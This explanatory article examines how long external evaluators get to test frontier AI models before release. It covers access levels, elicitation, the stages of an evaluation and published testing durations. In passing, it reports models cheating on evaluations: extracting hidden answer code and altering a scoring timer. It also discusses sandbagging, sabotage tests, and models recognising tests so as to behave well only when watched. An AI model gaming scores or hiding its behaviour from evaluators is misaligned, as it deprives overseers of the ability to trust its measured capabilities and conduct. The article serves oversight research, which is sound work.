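# Guaranteed minimum testing time for external evaluators of frontier AI models

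## Who tests AI models before release, and what is an access window?

External evaluation of an AI model is testing by an organisation outside the company that built it. Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often let a few outside organisations test a new model before release. These evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who give the model its tasks. The developer usually decides when this testing starts and how long it lasts. Under proposals for a guaranteed minimum testing time, a law, code of practice, technical standard or contract would set the shortest permitted length in advance.

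The models at issue are "frontier" models, a term without a sharp boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, gives a working description in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In its first year, it picked systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones on general-purpose abilities. It judged this partly by the amount of computing power used in training, which tends to rise with capability. The institute acknowledges that this method could miss other risky systems.

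Developers have several reasons to let outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites blind spots, the danger of self-confirmation, and the company's hope of fostering trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this material to evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

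The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes between checking the developer's own tests, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and providing expertise that the company lacks. Testing time matters for all three, but probably most when evaluators use their own methods, which the Forum says often takes substantial time and resources. None of this work certifies that a model is safe. UK AISI, writing before February 2025, thought the science was too young for that.

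### Nonprofits, government institutes and paid testers

The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure model use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement, and METR does that kind of independent work after release. An evaluator needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, which gives the developer power over the timetable.

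Government institutes can bring national-security expertise that private groups lack. They include UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, work with the British and American institutes led to concrete improvements in the company's systems.

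Developers also pay some testers. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI recruits dozens of experts in fields such as nuclear weapons, disinformation and healthcare for its red teams, and instructs them to try to make a model misbehave. Some of these experts decline payment. OpenAI also convenes panels of specialists who test the model on their own scenarios and score how much it would help a novice.

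Red-teamers largely follow the developer's brief, whereas independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research (which looks for models that covertly work against their developers) bring their own tests and have to make them work on an unfamiliar model in whatever time they get. This distinction is more useful than payment, because OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that the compensation never depends on the results.

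### From contract to launch

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, followed the usual order of events, beginning with a non-disclosure agreement. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published indicate that such agreements can classify an unreleased model's outputs, and any work the evaluator produces using the model, as OpenAI's confidential information. They can also require the evaluator to submit any planned publication to OpenAI for written approval.

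Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's output. It restricts information about the evaluation's timeline in the same way as the developer's name. The public therefore cannot know how long the evaluator has while a test is running, and can find out afterwards only if the evaluator or developer discloses it.

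Evaluators can do much of their work before they get access to a model. UK AISI writes and approves its experiments in advance, along with a draft of the report, because the launch may be imminent by then.

Next the developer gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. The model usually stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator's software sends it prompts through an API. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI gave it access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version (the name suggests one without the usual safety guardrails). METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes before its answer. Some evaluators start earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that assessors of its o3 model had received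 early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

METR then ran its suite of software tasks to estimate Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model that METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if the affected attempts were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Evaluators therefore have to work out what the scores mean as well as run the tasks.

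Evaluators share their findings with the developer before the public. UK AISI wants enough time to check its results and report them before deployment, so that the developer can still strengthen its safeguards if testing finds a weakness.

The developer then reviews what the evaluator may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review concerned confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

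A developer describes its own tests and safeguards in a system card, a report that it publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes a series of evaluations run before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, the same day as METR's summary.

The term "release" is also ambiguous. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and planned general availability for the following weeks. A testing period that ends at the preview is shorter than one that ends at general availability, so a rule about testing "before release" has to specify which of the two counts as release.

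Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). This began to change in September 2026, when several companies promised evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research welcomed the commitment in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that much depends on how companies carry it out. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, though the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. A testing period before each launch matters less for a team that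 works inside a company all year, but it still matters for everyone who tests from outside.

### What evaluators can reach, and what they must draw out

Two evaluators with the same number of days can have very different opportunities, depending on how deep their access goes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use three levels:

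- *Black-box access* lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought.
- *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data.
- *White-box access* opens the model's internal states fully to inspection and alteration, and lets the evaluator set the objective of any further training.

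METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the raw chain of thought and "railfree" version, was black-box under this scheme. Deeper access can make up for some lack of time. Charnock and colleagues note that access to the model's probabilities gives more precise estimates from fewer samples, but that evaluators typically need more time to use the additional access.

A model does not show everything it can do at the first request, so evaluators try to bring out its full capabilities, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, allow more computing budget, train the model further or get round its safeguards. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold (OpenAI calls it a "harness"), the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did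 better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier steps in a way that kept the relevant details, so a tester with a simpler scaffold would have underestimated the model.

Evaluators cannot finish this work before they get access to the model. UK AISI can write its elicitation guidelines in advance, but it leaves the final prompts and settings open because it has to tune them on the model itself.

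### Four lengths of time

When a company or newspaper reports that evaluators had "a month" or "a week" with a model, the figure may mean several things. In a hypothetical example, a developer opens its interface to an evaluator on Monday 1 June, closes it on the evening of Friday 19 June, and launches the model on Tuesday 30 June.

The evaluator could query the model only from 1 to 19 June. This *access window* lasted 15 business days, meaning weekdays that are not public holidays. The *calendar gap* between first access and launch was longer, at 29 days. It is the most favorable number for the developer, who could truthfully say that outside testing began a month before release.

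*Active testing time* is the part of the window in which the evaluator is working on the model. If the interface fails for two days and the evaluator waits three more for its usage allowance to reset, ten days remain. Such losses are realistic. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often share a single interface with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps. If the developer also replaces the checkpoint on 15 June, the evaluator gets at most five days with the version that the public will use.

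The figures are also harder to interpret because some of an evaluator's work doesn't need access to the model. UK AISI estimated that its lightest, mostly automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. An evaluator can do some of that checking and reporting after the access window closes, if enough time remains before launch for the findings to matter.

The remaining length is the time *promised in advance*, which is zero in the example. The evaluator had 15 business days because the developer allowed them, but the developer could have closed the interface after four. A guaranteed minimum window is an access window whose minimum length is set in advance. The best-known figure is 20 business days, or about four calendar weeks, from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply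 with the EU's AI Act.

A guaranteed minimum lets evaluators plan, even though a developer can voluntarily grant more time. An organisation that knows it will have four weeks can reserve staff and computing power and begin a study that needs three. If it only hopes for four weeks because it was given four before, starting that study is a risk, and it may sensibly choose quick tests that it is sure to finish.

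A guarantee also protects testing time when training runs late. Under an informal arrangement, the developer can keep the announcement date and shorten the testing. Under a guarantee, it has to postpone the launch or hand over a checkpoint sooner. An earlier checkpoint may differ from the model that is released, a problem that Charnock and colleagues raise about longer windows. A well-drafted guarantee would therefore specify which version the evaluator must receive and how long the evaluator must have access to it.

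*Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, an older post, quotes METR's description of its first work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures". METR already wanted third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments instead.

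## How long have external evaluators had?

Since September 2024, most external evaluators whose testing time is public have had between three working days and about three weeks with a model. Outside experts spent months on some earlier models, and a few companies have since reported longer testing periods in surveys. The evidence is incomplete because developers and evaluators choose whether to disclose these figures, and often don't.

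miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures up to April 2026. The author did the research with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected the results, and asks readers to verify them in the original documents. Three entries agree with other sources. OpenAI gives the same duration for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini in its system card of April 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gives the same dates for its own testing of GPT-5.5. The Future of Life Institute recorded the same start date for UK AISI's access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where the table below credits only miclchen, the figure rests on that compilation.

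Figures for newer models are scarcer. METR listed the kinds of access OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave no dates or duration. The summary in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* mentions an "assessment period" without dating it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI's contribution mentions only a "limited amount of testing time".

| Model and launch | Evaluator | Access dates | Stated duration | Source |
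|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment from August 2022 | – | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | – | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Red-teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | – | miclchen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September 2024 | – | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September 2024 | – | miclchen |
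| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Most work in one week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI (15 days); miclchen (both) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July; preliminary results on 1 August | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September 2025 | Less than a week | Future of Life Institute (start date); miclchen (both) |
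| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November; preliminary findings on 14 November | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | From 13 November 2025 | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | – | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | Three working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | – | One week | miclchen |
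| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026 | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | – | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited preview) | METR | – | – | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | UK AISI | – | "Limited" | OpenAI |

Evaluators of the same model can get quite different amounts of time. For Claude Opus 4.6, US CAISI had a week and UK AISI had three working days. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on a Saturday, 12 days before the launch, and a second on the following Monday. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing window was shorter than those 12 days, and it declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

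Active testing time is harder still to establish. miclchen reports that US CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two to three days of red-teaming. In SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, three of its biologists spent about 22 hours in total talking to the model, and the organisation also ran benchmark tests. SecureBio received two checkpoints in that time and ran its knowledge benchmarks on the later one, so it may have had much less than eight days with the version it reported on. Some groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro worked on it full-time, while others spent one to three days a week on it. For the part-time groups, "a number of weeks" could mean only a few days of work.

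### The same windows in business days

The EU Code of Practice uses business days, but developers and evaluators usually report calendar days or a round number of weeks. The conversions below count both the first and last day of access.

METR had access to o1-preview from Tuesday 3 September to Monday 9 September 2024, which is five business days. It had received o1-mini on Wednesday 28 August, which gave it eight business days with that model, excluding the US Labor Day holiday.

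GPT-5 comes closest to 20 business days. METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August, a span of 17 business days by this count. If METR kept its access until 6 August, the day before launch, it had 20. This is unlikely, because OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no external evaluator had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before release, and METR described its evaluation as three weeks long.

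For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had nine weekdays between the first checkpoint and its preliminary findings, or eight business days if Veterans Day counts as a holiday. SecureBio's window for GPT-5.5 spanned Easter and contained six weekdays, but only four business days in England, where Good Friday and Easter Monday are public holidays. A rule that uses business days therefore has to specify which holiday calendar applies.

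UK AISI had about as little time with Anthropic's models. It had at most five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the launch, and three with Claude Opus 4.6. The eight days reported for Claude Opus 4.5 were probably calendar days, since eight business days would have run up to the day of the launch. If so, they included six business days.

The difference between calendar and working days may also explain an apparent disagreement about o3. OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days", whereas METR, as quoted by miclchen, said three weeks. The two accounts agree if OpenAI meant working days. If it meant calendar days, the period contained only 10 or 11 working days, and METR may have included some work that OpenAI left out, such as analysis after METR's access ended. OpenAI did not specify which it meant, so METR could have had either three-quarters of a 20-day minimum or about half.

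### From months to days at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and the groups that assess its models had recently received just days for evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, by contrast, had undergone six months of testing. The sources attributed the change to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

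METR's testing periods from the preceding months fit this account. It had five business days with o1-preview and seven days with GPT-4.5, in an earlier checkpoint than the version OpenAI released. The account fits o3 itself less well, since METR worked on that model for at least 15 days. The newspaper's account and METR's longer period can both be true, because the newspaper's sources were also describing OpenAI's internal testing, and other outside groups may have had less time than METR.

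The comparison with GPT-4 needs more caution. OpenAI began to recruit outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had access. OpenAI asked them to probe the model qualitatively and give general feedback, whereas METR's later work consisted largely of running an agent through a fixed suite of tasks, which follows a different timetable. Red-teamers had about ten weeks with GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024 and continued until late June. The sources' account of a cut from months to days may well be accurate for people who did qualitative probing, but that does not mean METR or UK AISI once had six months and lost it, and no published figures suggest that they did.

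In 2023 and early 2024, specialist evaluators often had no access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. The next entry on its list of evaluations, for GPT-4o, dates from August 2024, almost 17 months after the entry for GPT-4 and Claude and three months after GPT-4o's launch. In between, Google DeepMind gave UK AISI minimal access to a model before release. METR apparently had no testing time before release for much of this period, so the five business days it had with o1-preview were some improvement.

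### The longest windows that companies report

The Future of Life Institute has twice asked AI companies for the longest continuous access that any external evaluator had before a model was deployed. Companies choose from a list of ranges. The 2025 answers come from the institute's survey that year, and the later ones from its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

| Company | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
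|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: over 2 and up to 3 weeks | GPT-5.5: over 2 and up to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Gemini 3.1 Pro: over 2 and up to 3 weeks |
| xAI | Grok 4: over 5 weeks | Did not respond |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: no duration | Claude Opus 4.7: no duration |
| Meta | No external testing mentioned | Muse Spark: no duration |

Five full weeks contain 25 business days, so xAI's answer, if accurate, is well above the EU figure. Google DeepMind's answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro may or may not reach it, since the range is from just over 15 business days to 25. OpenAI reported that its longest windows were 15 business days or fewer in both years. Of the other companies in the 2026 index, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing of its GLM-5 model before release, and the institute found no public mention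 of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

These answers are weaker evidence than a dated report from an evaluator. xAI did not name its evaluators, and Google DeepMind did not name them individually in 2025, so outsiders cannot check the companies' figures against the evaluators' own accounts. A company's longest testing window also does not show how long its evaluators typically had. OpenAI's answer for GPT-5.5 implies that at least one evaluator had more than two weeks, but SecureBio had eight days with the same model.

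It is also somewhat unclear what "before deployment" means in these answers. Google DeepMind's testers had a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled "Preview 05-06". Developers sometimes open a preview to the public while they prepare the full release. If that happened here, part of the five weeks could have come after people were already using the model. A company's own employees may also be using a model before external testing ends. OpenAI told the institute in both years that external testers finished their work after the model was already in broad use inside the company, while xAI in 2025 and Meta in 2026 gave the opposite answer. Even a long testing window can therefore begin too late for risks that arise from internal use, such as a model sabotaging the developer's research.

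### Why the figures do not form a trend

METR's testing time at OpenAI grew from five business days for o1-preview to about three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given evaluators a lot more access than usual to GPT-5. The table shows a steep fall if the series starts with GPT-4 in 2023, but a clear rise from o1-preview to GPT-5. It contains too few models to settle which description is better, and the evaluators change from row to row.

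Some of the variation probably reflects how much each model differed from its predecessor. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR mainly asked whether the model was a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, which it had already examined at length. It could rely on that earlier analysis and on OpenAI's assurances that nothing important about the training had changed, so its two weeks may have been more adequate than the three it had in the summer. Google DeepMind's shorter window for Gemini 3.1 Pro may have a similar explanation, since the company told the Future of Life Institute that it regarded the previous version, 3.0 Pro, as its most recent new flagship model for the purposes of its safety framework. But this can't explain all of the variation, since UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 are very short even for an update.

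The published figures are also not a random sample. METR lists ten evaluations that it carried out with a developer's cooperation up to the end of 2025, and miclchen gives METR's testing time for six of them. Evaluators have a reason to mention testing time when it was short, because it helps readers judge how far to trust the results. METR wrote that it had done its o3 work in "only three weeks", and UK AISI listed its limited testing time among the weaknesses of its GPT-6 Astra results. Companies, however, were answering a question about their longest window. The typical window could therefore lie anywhere between the short figures and the long ones.

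A single figure per model also doesn't show when the evaluators' access ended relative to the launch. SecureBio lost access to GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later, going by the date on its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). That interval left time to analyse the results and act on them, but also for OpenAI to change the model or its safeguards after SecureBio had finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of the cyber safeguards. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities before the limited preview of June 2026 and assessed its biological safeguards after the preview had begun.

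## What can evaluators do in a few days, and what can they not?

In a few days, an evaluator can run tests it has already built, compare the new model with older ones and notice obvious faults. That is usually too little time to find the upper limit of the model's abilities, design new tests for unexpected behaviour, or work out whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. More staff and computing power help only up to a point, because several parts of the work have to happen in order.

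### The stages of an evaluation

*Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) grades the answers. It leaves out agent tests and expert red-teaming, although many of its practices also apply to agents. The table below follows the guide's stages and adds details from METR and UK AISI.

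| Stage | What evaluators can prepare | What has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the model | Contract terms, accounts, and connecting code tried on older models | Checking that the new interface works and serves the right version |
| Adapting tasks and scaffold | Building both and testing them on public models | Adjusting tools, answer formats and token budgets |
| Trial runs | Rehearsals on older models | A few tasks at a time, before any full run |
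| Debugging | Repairs to known faults in the tasks | Continues alongside all the runs |
| Elicitation | Guidelines, and separate sets of questions for tuning and scoring | Tuning prompts and settings, before the final runs |
| Full runs | Choice of tasks and number of attempts | Follows tuning; many tasks can run at once |
| Reading transcripts | An automated monitor, checked on older models' transcripts | Starts as the first runs finish; may lead to further elicitation |
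| Re-runs | Only spare time and computing power | Follows a fault, a better scaffold or a new checkpoint |
| Analysis | Statistical code and criteria for judging the results | Mostly follows the final runs |
| Writing up | A draft with gaps for the results | Follows the analysis; the developer's review comes next |

Evaluators can rehearse much of this on models that already exist. The UK AI Security Institute periodically runs its test suites on public models, so it has scores ready for comparison when a new model arrives. But evaluators can't learn everything about an unreleased model's interface this way. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interface had no option for requesting several candidate responses at once. The scaffold therefore used more tokens per action, and METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had allowed. Evaluators also have to check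 that the developer is serving the model properly, because a configuration error can weaken it without visible signs. One way to check is to compare the first results with the developer's own scores.

Elicitation constrains the order of the work more than any other stage. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the test questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Evaluators should not look at the last set while they are still tuning, because they could then fit their prompts to those questions and overestimate the model. The final run therefore has to wait until tuning is finished. If someone finds a better scaffold the next day, the evaluator must either tune and run everything again or report a score that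 it knows is too low. Elicitation has no obvious end point, so in practice the deadline probably often determines when it stops.

Evaluators can read transcripts while other runs continue, but what they find may change the results. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and staff who read them confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

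Other errors made the estimate too low. METR's staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier checkpoint and identified seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result because searching only failed runs can only push the estimate up. Neither correction changed METR's conclusion about risk, but both required people to read what the model had done.

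### METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's published, dated log of this evaluation shows how little of a testing period may be left for the final model. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and, the next day, an interface that showed the model's reasoning. OpenAI supplied another checkpoint on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

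METR produced the results in its published report after the bug warning, except where it refers to the early checkpoint. If the preliminary report already contained the main results, METR had at most three days to produce them.

It could work this fast because it already had its tasks, scaffold and monitor, and had used the early checkpoint to look for broken tasks. It also did some of the work in parallel. On 5 November it sent OpenAI questions about the model's training and about how OpenAI used the model internally. The answers to the most critical questions arrived on 10 November, while testing was under way.

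METR left some checks incomplete. To test whether a different scaffold would bring out more ability, it tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one that automatically condenses earlier steps. Both seemed to do worse than METR's scaffold, but the comparison was only approximate because, for infrastructure reasons, METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks.

METR also checked the model's reasoning for signs of "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below its real ability, in only 81 transcripts. Some of these came from the early checkpoint, and METR hoped to cover all its main runs in future evaluations. A monitor flagged seven transcripts, all false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real ones. METR thought sandbagging unlikely but had no good way to rule it out.

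With more time, METR could probably have compared scaffolds properly and sampled more transcripts. More time alone might not have settled whether the model was sandbagging, because METR expected the model to recognise METR's tasks as tests fairly easily.

### Which kinds of test take longest?

The UK AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing in its early plans. "Light" tests are automated and take a few days. If they show a worrying increase in ability, the institute moves to "standard" testing, which takes one to two weeks. In this tier, staff tune the elicitation by hand, develop new attacks on the safeguards and bring in some expert red-teamers. A large jump in ability, or worrying findings from standard testing, leads to "elevated" testing, which can take several weeks and includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people.

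If "a few days" means three days and "several weeks" means three weeks, a model that goes through every tier needs 23 to 28 business days before the final report. Most models would not need every tier, but the most dangerous ones would. The institute described the tiers as an ideal that it was still working towards, and it did not know how often a light test would miss something that a heavier one would catch. If that happens often, light tests are a poor way to decide which models need heavier ones.

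Studies with human participants are hard to shorten. In one trial for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave twenty biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours over three days to plan novel biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Several experts then graded each report. The company can recruit participants and write the grading scheme beforehand, but it can't give them less time without changing what the trial measures.

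In another of Anthropic's trials, experts used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. They had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6, and their average scores were 0.50, 0.61 and 0.52. The scores ranked in order of the days allowed rather than the age of the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the difference. A shorter trial could therefore make a new model look less helpful than its predecessor when it isn't.

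Even the developer doesn't always have time to run such studies on the final version. Anthropic ran its biological red-teaming and human trials on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6 because they take longer, and used automated tests to check that the snapshot's abilities were comparable to the final model's. Outside evaluators could do the same if the developer gave them an early checkpoint and later a few days with the final model.

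These estimates may also be getting out of date, because AI models can now do much of the programming. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that model, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, though it judged that risk small in this case. It also warned that hurried staff may accept code they don't fully understand. An outside evaluator could reduce the risk of a model influencing its own tests by using a different developer's model, but its staff would still need time to review the code.

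### What evaluators say they could not establish

To show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, an evaluator must estimate the most it could do with a good scaffold of tools and prompts. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, METR found that neither did better than the best public model it had tested. But METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities, because their scores had improved substantially after a little work on the scaffold and they still often failed in ways that METR thought it might be able to fix. The low scores therefore partly reflected the limited time METR had to improve the scaffold.

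That December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) were similarly cautious about the full o1 model, describing their findings as a preliminary and partial assessment of its abilities at one point in time. They warned that an updated version might give different results, and that nobody should read the report as a judgment on whether o1 was safe to release. (US AISI has since been renamed US CAISI.) These warnings would apply to some extent after any length of testing, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of limited testing time than METR's statement on o1-preview.

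METR had longer with o3 and found that the model tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, which was to make code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs but thought that it might not be visible there. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety if they test a model only after its training is complete. A longer testing period just before launch would not fully address this concern, since METR also wanted testing during development.

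UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when working inside an AI company. According to Anthropic's system card, UK AISI found no sabotage. It added that it had used a limited number of scenarios, had not tested other routes to harm, and might have missed a model that sabotages very rarely or waits until it is confident that nobody will catch it. US CAISI had a week with the same model and spent part of it testing whether Opus 4.6 could give biology experts accurate protocols and ideas they could act on. Neither institute had time to cover the other's subject in depth, so the number of organisations with access may matter as much as the number of days each one gets. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 were similarly narrow, covering only biology and biosecurity.

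Evaluators still faced this problem in late 2026, when UK AISI cautioned that it had limited time with GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own conclusion that the model posed a low risk in automating AI research. This agreement is useful, but it doesn't show how thoroughly METR was able to test the model.

Security can also delay or prevent testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI was able to test Claude Mythos 5 but not its successor, Mythos 5.1. After an incident in security testing, Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. Evaluators need a secure environment before they can test models with strong hacking skills. They can build much of it in advance, but only if they know what the developer will require.

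### Why test recognition makes evaluations longer

Apollo Research's work depends on the model behaving as it would in real use. In preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found no serious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. According to the summary Apollo wrote with Anthropic, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because, given these remarks, it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. Apollo and Anthropic also wrote that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

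A model that behaves well in a test may be disposed to behave well, or it may do so only when it thinks someone is checking. Repeating the same test can't show which is true. The evaluator has to make the scenarios more realistic, measure whether the model still recognises them as tests, and run the behavioural tests again.

The better a model is at recognising tests, the more runs an evaluator needs to catch it sabotaging tasks, and the number rises steeply. Suppose that a model sabotages a proportion *p* of the tasks it takes to be real, never sabotages a task it recognises as a test, and recognises a proportion *r* of the tests. The evaluator will see sabotage in a proportion (1 − *r*) × *p* of the runs. If *p* is 1% and the model never recognises a test, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it recognises 45% of the tests, the evaluator needs about 550 runs,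 and if it recognises 99%, about 30,000. More computing power can deal with moderate recognition, but near-perfect recognition calls for a better test. The evaluator also has to spend time measuring *r*, because it doesn't know the value in advance.

UK AISI's results for Opus 4.6 suggest that this measurement is itself difficult. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. On that measure alone, test recognition seemed to have become less of a problem. But UK AISI also asked the models directly:

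| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
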